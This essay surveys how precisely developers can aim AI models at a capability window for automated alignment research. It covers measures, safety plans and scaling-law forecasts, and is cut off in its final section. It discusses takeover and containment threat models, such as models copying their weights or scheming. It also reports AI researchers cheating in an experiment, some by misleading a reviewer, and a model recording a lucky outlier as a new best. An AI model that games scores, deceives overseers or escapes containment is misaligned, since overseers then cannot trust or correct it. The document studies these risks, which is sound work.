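# How precisely can developers aim an AI model at a target capability level?

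## What a capability level is and what it means to aim at one

Large language models are AI systems, trained on huge amounts of text and other data, that can answer questions, write programs and, with suitable software around them, carry out long jobs on a computer. A model's capability level is the difficulty of the tasks it can do, on a stated measure and under stated test conditions. Developers usually want that level to be as high as possible. Some plans for making AI safe instead require a model that is good enough to do research on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) but not so capable that nobody can check or contain it. The range between those two levels is a capability window.

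Such a plan works only if developers can produce a model whose capability level falls inside the window. Overshoot means the model comes out above the window, and undershoot means it comes out below. The aiming error is the difference between the level a developer intended or predicted and the level the model actually has. The size of this error depends partly on how a model acquires its capability level and partly on the method used to measure it.

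### Where the level comes from

Developers influence a model's capability level indirectly, by choosing its training compute, size and training data. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) points out that these "describe inputs, not capability by themselves."

The largest inputs go into pretraining, the phase in which a network repeatedly predicts text and an algorithm adjusts its internal connections after each mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, reports that this phase takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Before it starts, the developer must decide how big the network will be, roughly what data it will train on and how much computing to use. During the run, engineers track the loss, the average error of the model's text predictions, which they can forecast with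 fitted formulas known as scaling laws. But they cannot tell from the loss whether the model can find a security flaw or design an experiment. Someone has to test for that, on the finished model or on a checkpoint, a saved copy from partway through training.

Post-training is all the training that follows. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or an automatic checker approve of. The developer commits to much less in advance at this stage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between rounds of post-training and testing until the model meets the specification. This is a crude form of aiming with feedback, at least for whatever the tests cover.

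The last two ingredients are outside the trained network. One is computing time when the model is used. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and they do better when they can write more of it. The gain varies widely between tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested models on 544 questions that most people find easy. It grouped the questions into families of four close variants and counted a family as solved only if all sixteen attempts, four per question, were correct. When the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was turned from high to low, with no change to the network, the share of maths and symbol-manipulation families it solved fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while the share of vision families fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%.

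The other outside factor is the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory or a way to organise long tasks. Anyone with access to the model can build a better scaffold later, so the developer controls this factor least.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, capability improvements have come increasingly from post-training and computing time at use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from bigger training runs. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, finds that on three of its four measures, models that reason before answering showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. This shift helps developers aim by giving them more chances to examine and adjust the model, but it also makes aiming harder because the same network now shows different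 levels under a wider range of conditions.

Elicitation is the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing time that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Any measured capability level depends on the elicitation used. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, picks a scaffold and fixes spurious failures on a small development set of tasks before it runs the real test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview treats each configuration of a model as a separate model and draws its trend line through the best one.

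### The time horizon

METR's own measure is the time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it. They first had skilled professionals attempt most of a set of software and research tasks against the clock, more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours in all. The shortest tasks took seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. One eight-hour task was to rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it ran thirty times faster. Each task's rating is the geometric mean of the successful human times, or a researcher's estimate where no usable human time existed. The models then tried each task about eight times, and the team fitted this curve to the results:

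p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at x = 0. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. For OpenAI's o3, a leading model of early 2025, h was about 110 minutes.

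The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long a model can work unattended. METR notes that AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also depends heavily on the chosen success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter than at 50%, so a safety plan that called for "a two-hour model" would have to specify the success rate.

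Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor does not always take the same improvement in capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, suspects that horizons also become less meaningful for very long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she observes that month-long projects usually split into shorter pieces that several people can do in parallel. If they split cleanly enough, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any length, and longer horizons would mean little. She thinks projects probably won't split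 that cleanly.

### The capabilities index

The second measure starts from benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that developers report scores on. A single benchmark is useful only for a while: early models all score near zero, later ones all score near 100%, and many pairs of models never take the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into one scale using item-response theory, the statistics behind many school examinations. Their formula is

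expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that sets how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. Nobody supplies C or D by hand. The researchers took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and had a computer search for the values that reproduce those scores best. Models that took two benchmarks in common reveal which of the two is harder, and those overlaps tie the whole scale together. The curve is the same as METR's. What differs is where difficulty comes from: METR gets it from timed humans, the index from the AI scores themselves.

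Take some invented numbers. A developer intends to build a model with C = 2.0 and ends up with C = 2.5, an aiming error of 0.5. Three benchmarks, all with slope 2, would show this:

| Benchmark | Expected score at C = 2.0 | Expected score at C = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (D = 0) | 98% | 99% |
| Medium (D = 1.5) | 73% | 88% |
| Hard (D = 2.5) | 27% | 50% |

For the intended model on the medium benchmark, the formula gives σ(2 × (2.0 − 1.5)) = σ(1) ≈ 0.73. The same overshoot raises the hard score by 23 points and the easy score by one point, so a developer who tested only on the easy benchmark would think the model had almost exactly hit the target. Someone who knew only that the finished model scored 50% on the hard benchmark could use the formula to work out that C = 2.5 and predict a score of 88% on the medium benchmark without running it.

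The zero point and unit size of a capability scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI's public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on its collection of 41 benchmarks, sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, which uses hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, and its scores do not match the public ones.

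Epoch AI holds that, in theory, a 10-point jump is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, disputes that any measure of AI capability has units of equal size, arguing that a small step in a score may be a large step in what people care about, or the reverse. If Lewis is right, a developer can still tell whether a model landed above or below a threshold, provided that a higher score means a more capable model. But the developer cannot say that a 4-point miss at 160 is as serious as one at 140.

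### Why "human-level" is not a point on the scale

Ho and colleagues concede that one number cannot cleanly capture a model's capabilities. A model has a capability profile, a pattern of strengths and weaknesses across skills, which both measures reduce to a single score.

Reducing a model's abilities to a single level loses less information than one might expect when comparing AI models. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight groups of abilities for several systems and found profiles of much the same shape at different overall levels, strong on language and factual memory and weak on planning actions. There are exceptions, such as Claude models, which did better than the index formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

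A single number cannot describe how a model compares with people, because people have a different profile of strengths and weaknesses. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, human volunteers or staff working with pen and paper were least accurate on maths and symbol manipulation (76%) and most accurate on vision (84%). The AI models showed the reverse order, from 98% on the maths group down to 83% on vision. The two sets of questions were not identical, so only the order of the skills can be compared. As a model's overall score rises, it passes people at one skill long before another, so no single value of the index marks the point at which it overtakes them.

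Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, shows how much a model's ability can vary within a single line of work. One of Anthropic's tests measures how much a model can speed up language-model training code, and the company equates a fourfold speedup with four to eight hours of skilled human work. The model averaged nearly 52-fold, far more than a skilled person would be expected to achieve in a working day. Yet when an engineer asked whether Anthropic's own programming interface rejects two user messages in a row, the model confidently gave two contradictory answers before a quick test, done at the engineer's request, showed which was right. In another task, it kept rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement and recorded an outlier as a new best. Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to replacing its research scientists.

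Newer models have not closed this gap. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adding much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave the two models at the top of the ECI that month tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and both fell short of the organisation's standard for an employee. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

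This means that a developer following a safety plan could hit the intended index score exactly and still miss the window. Skill at alignment research and skill at escaping containment are different parts of the profile, and a model can be better at one of them than its overall score suggests.

### Predicting, measuring, choosing and dating

People tend to conflate four questions when they discuss "predicting AI capabilities", even though evidence about one can be weak evidence about another.

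People often ask when any developer's model will reach a given level. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line and got a time horizon of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Such a trend combines the whole industry's spending, chips, ideas and release schedules. It could hold even if every company misjudged its own next model, or fail because one company postponed a launch. Release dates aren't part of the measure itself; Nguyen and Fithian point out that they enter only when someone plots the results.

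Predicting a level before training means estimating what one particular model will score, given its network, data, amount of compute and post-training. The date does not matter. A developer can predict the loss well but still be poor at predicting the skills that matter for a safety plan.

Measuring a model's capability during or after a training run doesn't require predicting it. Measurement errors come from the tests and the elicitation. These errors still limit how precisely developers can aim, because a developer cannot confirm that a model is within a target range narrower than the test's uncertainty.

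Choosing a level means producing it on purpose, which is what hitting a capability window requires. Good prediction isn't enough, because a developer might know exactly what every available recipe yields and find that none yields a strong alignment researcher with weak hacking skills. It may not be necessary either, since a developer could train in small steps, test each checkpoint and stop when the model reaches the window. That works only if the tests show what the model can really do and no single step skips the window entirely.

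## The safety plans that need a narrow capability window

Few people do alignment research, and they work at human speed. If AI models take over much of the work of building more capable models, these researchers may not have time to make each new model safe. Several safety plans therefore rely on AI models to do alignment research as well. The plans differ on how capable such a model has to be and on what sets the upper limit on its capability.

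### A roughly human-level researcher

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set out the best-known plan, which was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of compute, and use it to align superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) step by step. OpenAI gave a new team four years and promised it 20% of the compute the company had already secured.

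In *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), the host asked Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, what "human-level" meant. Leike thought about which research tasks people could hand over to AI, and in what order, rather than expecting a model to match people skill for skill. He wanted to hand over 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. If people still do a fraction r of the work at their old speed, the whole project can go at most 1/r times faster, even if the AI's share takes no time. Automating 90% of the work therefore allows at most a tenfold speedup, 99% a hundredfold and 99.9% a thousandfold. A model that falls short of the target still helps, but the work left to people limits the speedup.

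Leike bases the upper edge of the window on a different set of skills. He worried about a model that could lie coherently, break through security to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) elsewhere, or persuade an engineer to copy them. He wasn't troubled by a model that only knew more facts than any person. He proposed measuring the dangerous skills directly and comparing them with how much the model helped with research. If developers overshot the window, the model could deceive the people who relied on it while doing more work than they could inspect.

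Filan objected that a model that can solve misalignment has to be creative, plan towards goals and understand how models deceive people, and that this combination may already be dangerous. He asked what would be left for such a model to solve if OpenAI could already align it. Leike answered that the order in which models gain these skills is an empirical question. He also wanted to give the model small, self-contained tasks and combine the results, so that no model needed to pursue a long-term goal. This would waste some capability, which he accepted because a model used for in-house research doesn't have to compete with anyone's product. Filan doubted that the tasks could stay small, since choosing the next experiment requires context about the whole project. Leike thought the prompt could supply that context, and that people could judge a proposed direction on the spot instead of training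 the model on how the project turned out.

OpenAI never tested whether it could hit the window. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the company had dissolved their team and would fold it into its wider research. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute, and one of them added that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. The plan ended over staffing and compute, so its end isn't evidence either way about whether it was possible to hit the window.

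### Handing over just above the minimum

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, concerns a larger step than using AIs to help with research. Deferring to AIs means letting them do virtually all the work of building their successors, handling outside dangers and deciding strategy. Redwood considers this very risky to do in a hurry. If a developer has to do it anyway, Redwood recommends using AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires.

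The lower edge of the window depends as much on judgment as on technical skill. Redwood suggests, as a reasonable target, AIs that match top human experts at safety research, strategic decisions with little feedback, and messy conceptual questions. The AIs must also be sensible enough to make their successors wiser and better aligned than themselves. If they are, early flaws shrink with each generation, a condition Redwood calls the "Basin of Good Deference". AIs that fall short of the target might raise capabilities too fast or choose a bad strategy, and Redwood warns that a bad start could lead directly to catastrophe. If they fall short in one area and the developer knows it, people can keep doing that part of the work for a while.

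Risk rises gradually with capability, so the window has no sharp upper limit. Redwood would start with AIs whose thinking is no better than that of top human experts. More capable AIs are more likely to scheme (pursue their own aims while pretending to cooperate), harder to oversee and contain, and more dangerous if stolen. The best capability level for handing over is the one where a further increase would add as much risk from scheming as it removes from incompetence. Redwood expects that level to be hard to estimate, even when the decision has to be made.

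The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a similar threshold. In this detailed scenario, which its writers recommend rather than predict, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers, the pause comes in the mid-2030s at "top-expert-dominating AI" and may continue indefinitely if alignment stays unsolved.

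The scenario comes with a rough draft of a company roadmap for a harder case, in which one careful company leads its rivals by one to twelve months and any delay uses up some of that lead. The roadmap defines a minimum handoff level as the lowest general capability at which handing over would work, provided the company also aligned the model well and improved a few narrow skills. A model at that level can at least automate AI research and continuing safety work. By default, the company stops there, uses most of its lead to make the models trustworthy, and then hands over. Stopping earlier would give it less help from its models during the pause, and going further would add danger for little gain because the people checking the research would already be the bottleneck.

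The roadmap also defines a maximum controllable level, above which containment either fails or takes more resources than the work is worth. A window exists if the minimum handoff level is below this maximum, because the company can then prepare the handover while containment still works. Otherwise, the company loses reliable containment before its models are good enough, and the roadmap accepts some of that risk in exchange for more time at the useful level. According to the roadmap, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely result of its plan. It also predicts that real companies will raise capabilities past both levels too quickly and hand over too late. The roadmap takes its idea of handing over from Redwood's essay, so their agreement should not count as two independent judgments.

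### A frontier inside a safety range

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives a more general account. He defines a developer's capability frontier as the most powerful system it has built or deployed, and its safety range as extending up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range, either by extending the range or by holding back the frontier. So far this sets only an upper limit on capability, since a weak model is always inside the range.

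The window also has a lower limit if AIs have to help extend the range. *AI for AI safety*, by Carlsmith, describes a "sweet spot" where models are capable enough to radically improve safety research, risk assessment or coordination, but cannot disempower humanity given the precautions people have taken. Better precautions raise the upper limit. If a developer stops below the sweet spot, the extra time mainly helps human researchers. A developer that overshoots it depends on its AIs choosing not to take over. Carlsmith thinks the developer could still work safely there if it had made enough progress on AI motives, but he finds this much scarier.

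He isn't sure that the sweet spot exists, because AIs might become able to disempower people before they become very useful for safety. If it does exist, it might be so narrow that developers pass through it very quickly. Developers might also fail to get good safety work out of models that could do it, or fail to recognise that they had reached the sweet spot. A commenter on the essay adds that the safety range is ambiguous. The most capable model that a company could deploy safely if it did everything right may be far above the most capable one it can deploy safely with the coordination it actually has. A company that assumes ideal coordination when it estimates the upper end of its range will set it too high.

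### Would progress pause at human level?

Nick Bostrom gave the classic reason for doubt in *Superintelligence* (2014). Human level is a landmark for people, but nothing about it makes progress stop there, and he compared AI to a train that rushes through the human station without slowing down. He described the speed of improvement with a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

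Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Near human level, the system can contribute to that effort itself, so optimisation power grows as the system improves. Unless recalcitrance grows as fast, progress speeds up at the point where these plans require it to stop.

This argument concerns how long progress stays in the window. Even if progress crosses the window in a week, a developer that controls its own training can in principle stop inside it. But acceleration also makes the window harder to hit, because a single training run, or one batch of improvements devised by AIs, might carry the model from below the window to above it. In reply to a version of this worry, Leike said that large pretraining runs take months, during which the developer can use the model it already has, and that easy efficiency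 gains might be running out. His point about the length of pretraining runs is weaker now that more of the gains come from post-training and inference-time compute.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues against a distinct window for a different reason. It claims that AI skills are so uneven that there will be no clear gap in time between AI that can do expert machine-learning research on its own and the wide deployment of powerful agents. It also argues that safety will need many layers of protection and a lot of infrastructure, rather than one brilliant insight from an AI scientist. If this is right, developers who wait for a recognisable human-level moment will not see one. Hitting any single capability level precisely would also matter less, because models at many levels would each do part of the safety work.

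Redwood raises a more awkward problem for its own plan. Today's models need enormous amounts of data to learn what a person learns from a few examples. Some of the work that Redwood wants to hand over comes with very little data, so the AIs may have to learn as efficiently as the best human experts. But an AI that learned that efficiently could draw on far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime, and would soon surpass people in most fields. Meeting the minimum for this one skill would then push overall capability far above the window's upper edge. Redwood guesses that deference doesn't require such efficient learning, because AIs can compensate with more data and other advantages, but it isn't confident and counts the problem as a reason to find deference less attractive. The problem might be less severe if such learning took a great deal of computing, because an AI might then use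 it on only a few important research problems, without becoming superhuman at everything.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives the best argument that the lower edge is below the upper one. He expects that any AI capable of causing a loss of control could also do alignment research at the level of top human experts, because a rogue AI would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. So for some time before a disaster, somebody would probably have had AIs capable enough to help prevent it.

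Redwood is less sure of the order than Carlsmith. It considers a takeover before full automation of safety work unlikely, but doubts that a takeover requires all the same skills. The disagreement is about capability profiles. Breaking into computers gives quick feedback, and a model can practise it against an automatic checker. Deciding which safety evidence to believe gives almost no feedback. Current models tend to be better at skills with quick feedback, as METR's November update suggested. That pattern counts against Carlsmith's ordering, although it comes from models that are far from capable of a takeover. Even if he is right, his argument only shows that capable models would exist. He spends most of the essay on how developers could fail to get good research out of them safely.

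### Research that nobody can check

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why the missing feedback matters so much in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They assume throughout that the AIs doing the research are not scheming. Each generation of AIs helps people estimate the probability that the next generation is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys the next generation and repeats the process.

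Making the estimate involves what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and which people misjudge in systematic ways. One example is deciding what an honesty test implies about a model's behaviour in situations too dangerous to try. Another is combining many pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw. Suppose ten research papers each find that the next model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million. If all ten depend on one assumption about how models behave, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten mislead is at least one in twenty. A reader who treated the errors as independent could check every paper, find no mistakes and still be far too confident.

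Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to catch, partly because training on human approval leaves the mistakes that people tend to miss, and partly because copies of one model share blind spots. In most sciences, researchers correct their errors when later results go wrong, but in alignment the later result could be a misaligned model that the developer has already deployed.

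If they are right, a model that runs experiments well is still not capable enough for a handover. It would also have to make these judgments reliably the first time. More general capability doesn't necessarily help, because a more capable model produces more complex research, which is harder for people to evaluate. So the minimum capability needed for a handover may rise while the maximum at which people can still check the work falls.

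Carlsmith thinks this problem affects only part of the field. Much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, which people can evaluate fairly well, and he would automate that part first. A lot of automated experimental work could then improve the methods for judging the conceptual part. On his view, the plans need two minimum capability levels, a modest one for a research assistant whose results people can test and a much higher one for a system that takes over the decisions.

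### What could widen the window

A model doesn't need to be as capable if many copies of it can run quickly. Redwood expects AIs that think about as well as top experts to run more than 30 times faster than people, with thousands or even hundreds of thousands of copies at work. At 50 times human speed, an AI would do more than twelve years of work in three months. Redwood therefore sees little reason to hand over to smarter AIs just to save time. If people need a few months to prepare a safe handover anyway, it hardly matters whether the AIs then work 20 times or 500 times faster than people. But many fast copies of an expert-level model can still produce more work than people can supervise. Leike conceded that nobody could look at all the research of millions of virtual workers.

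The developer can also shape the model's capability profile. Redwood would train for conceptual safety research and careful judgment, and might accept extreme skill in something narrow such as mathematical proof. It would hold down general abilities that make hidden misalignment more likely, especially reasoning that people cannot read. In the best case, the model becomes useful well before it becomes dangerous. Commercial incentives work against this, since companies earn more from the checkable skills that speed up AI research, and Carlsmith worries that the skills needed for safety work will arrive much later. Shaping also requires better aim, because the developer has to get several abilities right in one model, some above a threshold and some below.

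The most important reply may be that the first AIs don't have to solve the whole problem. Leike expected a human-level AI researcher to work on aligning its successor, which would then work on aligning the next version. Bowkis and colleagues say this could work only if the capability gap between generations stays small enough for the older one to handle. Leahy and colleagues, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes, reject the idea, arguing that people need alignment before they can use AIs safely and effectively. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing AI safety group, draw a similar conclusion and would rather enhance human intelligence first.

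### What Anthropic's automated researchers could do

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) shows what models can already contribute to alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to fix in small open models, including deception, flattery and obedience to hidden instructions. For each failure, five copies of the model worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. A separate copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read their code and rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

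Each method was measured by the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that it closed on each of three to five safety benchmarks, and its score was the geometric mean of those fractions. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 40% of the gap on one and 10% on the other would score √(0.4 × 0.1) = 20%. A method that made no progress on one of the benchmarks would score zero, so the AI researchers couldn't win by fixing one benchmark and ignoring the others.

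For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the AI researchers had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people with at least a year in technical safety research, who had up to eight hours each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the people covered. The comparison favours the AI, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the AI's figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An AI researcher cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

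A smaller test comes closer to what the plans need, because the model doing the research was weaker than the model it worked on. Claude Sonnet 5, with an ECI of 156, wrote training data to correct an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, with an ECI of 158. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

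This puts the capability level needed for such work at an ECI of 156 or lower. It also supports the idea that one generation can help the next, though only across a small step of 2 points. At the ECI's original rate of about 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, 2 points correspond to a horizon about a third longer. The evidence doesn't show that a model could align a successor that scores 20 points higher.

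The work also covers a relatively easy kind of alignment research. People had chosen the failures and the tests, so the AI researchers always knew what counted as progress. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, where Bowkis and colleagues expect the trouble. Even the measured success is limited, because the check for lost abilities in the small models was too coarse to catch moderate damage, and scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures.

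The experiment also provides evidence about the upper edge of the window. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. Most cases were lucky re-runs of an unchanged model, but in eight the AI researcher tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of those eight methods ranked in the top three for its failure. Still, attempts to deceive an overseer appeared at the same capability level as useful research, which is the overlap Filan had worried about.

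Other evidence also suggests that safety research can start well below the frontier. According to *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, 64.4% of the safety results it examined needed either no model or only models behind the frontier. In another 32.9%, stronger models improved the work, but researchers had also established the main result with weaker ones. These figures concern the models that researchers studied or used in the past, so we can infer little from them about how capable an AI must be to do the research itself.

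### How precise the aim has to be

No plan gives the width of its window in units a developer could measure. Redwood also doubts that a developer in a hurry could be confident of hitting any particular target. The developer would instead improve the model as much as it could, then judge whether deferring looked better than the alternatives.

Whatever the units, the chance of success depends on how wide the window is compared with the usual aiming error. As an illustration, suppose that aiming errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation s. About two thirds of errors are then smaller than s. If the window has width w and the developer aims at the middle, the chance of landing inside is

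P(hit) = 2Φ(w / 2s) − 1

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A window one standard deviation wide gives a 38% chance, two standard deviations give 68%, and four give 95%. If s were 2 points on the ECI, those windows would be 2, 4 and 8 points wide. Real aiming errors may not follow this curve, and if large surprises are more common than it implies, even the widest of these windows offers less protection than 95% suggests.

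A developer that fears overshoot more than undershoot will aim below the middle. For a window two standard deviations wide, the odds change like this:

| Where the developer aims | Undershoot | Hit | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the window | 16% | 68% | 16% |
| Half a standard deviation below the middle | 31% | 62% | 7% |
| Lower edge | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| Half a standard deviation below the lower edge | 69% | 30% | 1% |

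The first step down more than halves the overshoot risk and lowers the hit probability by just six percentage points. Further reductions in risk lower the hit probability more. A developer that limits its overshoot risk to 1% has a 94% chance of a hit if the window is four standard deviations wide, 36% if it is two, and 8% if it is one.

Undershooting is the milder mistake if the developer notices it, because the developer can then train the model further. In the roadmap's scenario, though, each further attempt uses up part of a lead that may last only a few months. Unnoticed undershooting is worse, because the developer might hand over to AIs that lack the judgment the work requires. Aiming low is therefore safe only if the developer has tests that can detect when a model is too weak.

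Plans that rely on each generation of models to align the next also require developers to hit a capability window more than once. If five successive models each had to fall within their window on the first attempt, and their errors were independent, a 95% chance per model would give about a 77% chance that all five succeed, and a 68% chance per model would give about 15%. A developer that could discard a model that missed its window and try again would have better odds.

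All these figures assume that the developer knows where the window's edges are. If its estimate of the window's position is also wrong, by an amount that varies as much as its aiming error, the chance of hitting a window two standard deviations wide falls from 68% to 52%. More accurate control of training alone can't make up that difference, because the developer would still be aiming at the wrong place.

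## Predicting benchmark scores from smaller training runs

Developers choose a model's size and training data before pretraining starts, so they need to predict what the run will produce. They usually train a series of much smaller models in the same way, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the planned size. This method predicts loss very well but is much less consistent at predicting scores on downstream tasks, the tests people give a model after it has learned to predict text.

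### From size and data to loss

The standard formula for the loss of a pretrained model is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. Researchers find E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to small runs.

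The last two terms are power laws, so multiplying N or D by a given factor always shrinks its term by the same proportion. If α is 0.23, making the model ten times larger shrinks the size term by 41%, and the next tenfold increase removes 41% of what is left. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so developers can also use the formula to decide how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more data.

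The two most influential studies disagreed on how to divide compute between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) concluded that model size should grow much faster than data, while Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) concluded that the two should grow at the same rate. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), developers who followed the earlier advice trained their models on too little data. Later work traced the disagreement to differences in method, such as which parameters each study counted and how carefully it tuned its small models.

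Loss forecasts have a good record. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted the final loss of GPT-4, its leading model at the time, from a curve fitted to much smaller models. Marin, a project that publishes its models and training recipes, ran a more open test. Its *About Delphi* describes a series of models built to one recipe, the largest with 25 billion parameters and about 600 billion tokens of training text. The team registered its forecast of that model's loss in advance, so it couldn't choose a convenient curve afterwards. The forecast was within 0.2% of the result and took 1/300 of the compute used for the full run.

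Such accuracy requires extensive tuning of the small models. Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one of 268 million. They varied the training settings, such as how far each update moves the parameters. With only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it took 256 to get an accurate one. Small models are harder to tune. About 8% of random settings came close to the best possible loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million.

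The choice of small runs matters too. Many researchers keep the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, so that D = kN in every run. Suppose α and β are also equal, as they nearly are in practice. The formula then collapses to

L = E + (A + B/k^α) / N^α

The runs now determine only the sum in the brackets, so many pairs of A and B fit them equally well. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) show in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that this makes the fit unstable. A forecast at the same ratio of data to parameters can still be good. But developers often train a model on far more data per parameter than the classic ratio, because a smaller model is cheaper to use, and a forecast for such a model requires separate values of A and B.

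Errors also grow the further a curve extends beyond its data. When Lourie and colleagues compared independent fits, each based on 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data and spread apart further out, mostly because their estimates of E varied. In simulations for *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that standard confidence intervals were too narrow when the curve was extended to larger compute budgets. A developer that based its safety margin on such an interval would leave too little room for overshoot.

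### From loss to accuracy

To get from loss to a test score, researchers usually fit another curve:

accuracy = c + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here c is the score from pure guessing, a is the range between guessing and the best possible score, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of that range, and k sets how steep the curve is. The curve has the same S-shape as in the time horizon and the capabilities index, except that the score rises as the loss falls. L is often the loss on the test's correct answers, which also tends to follow the power-law formula.

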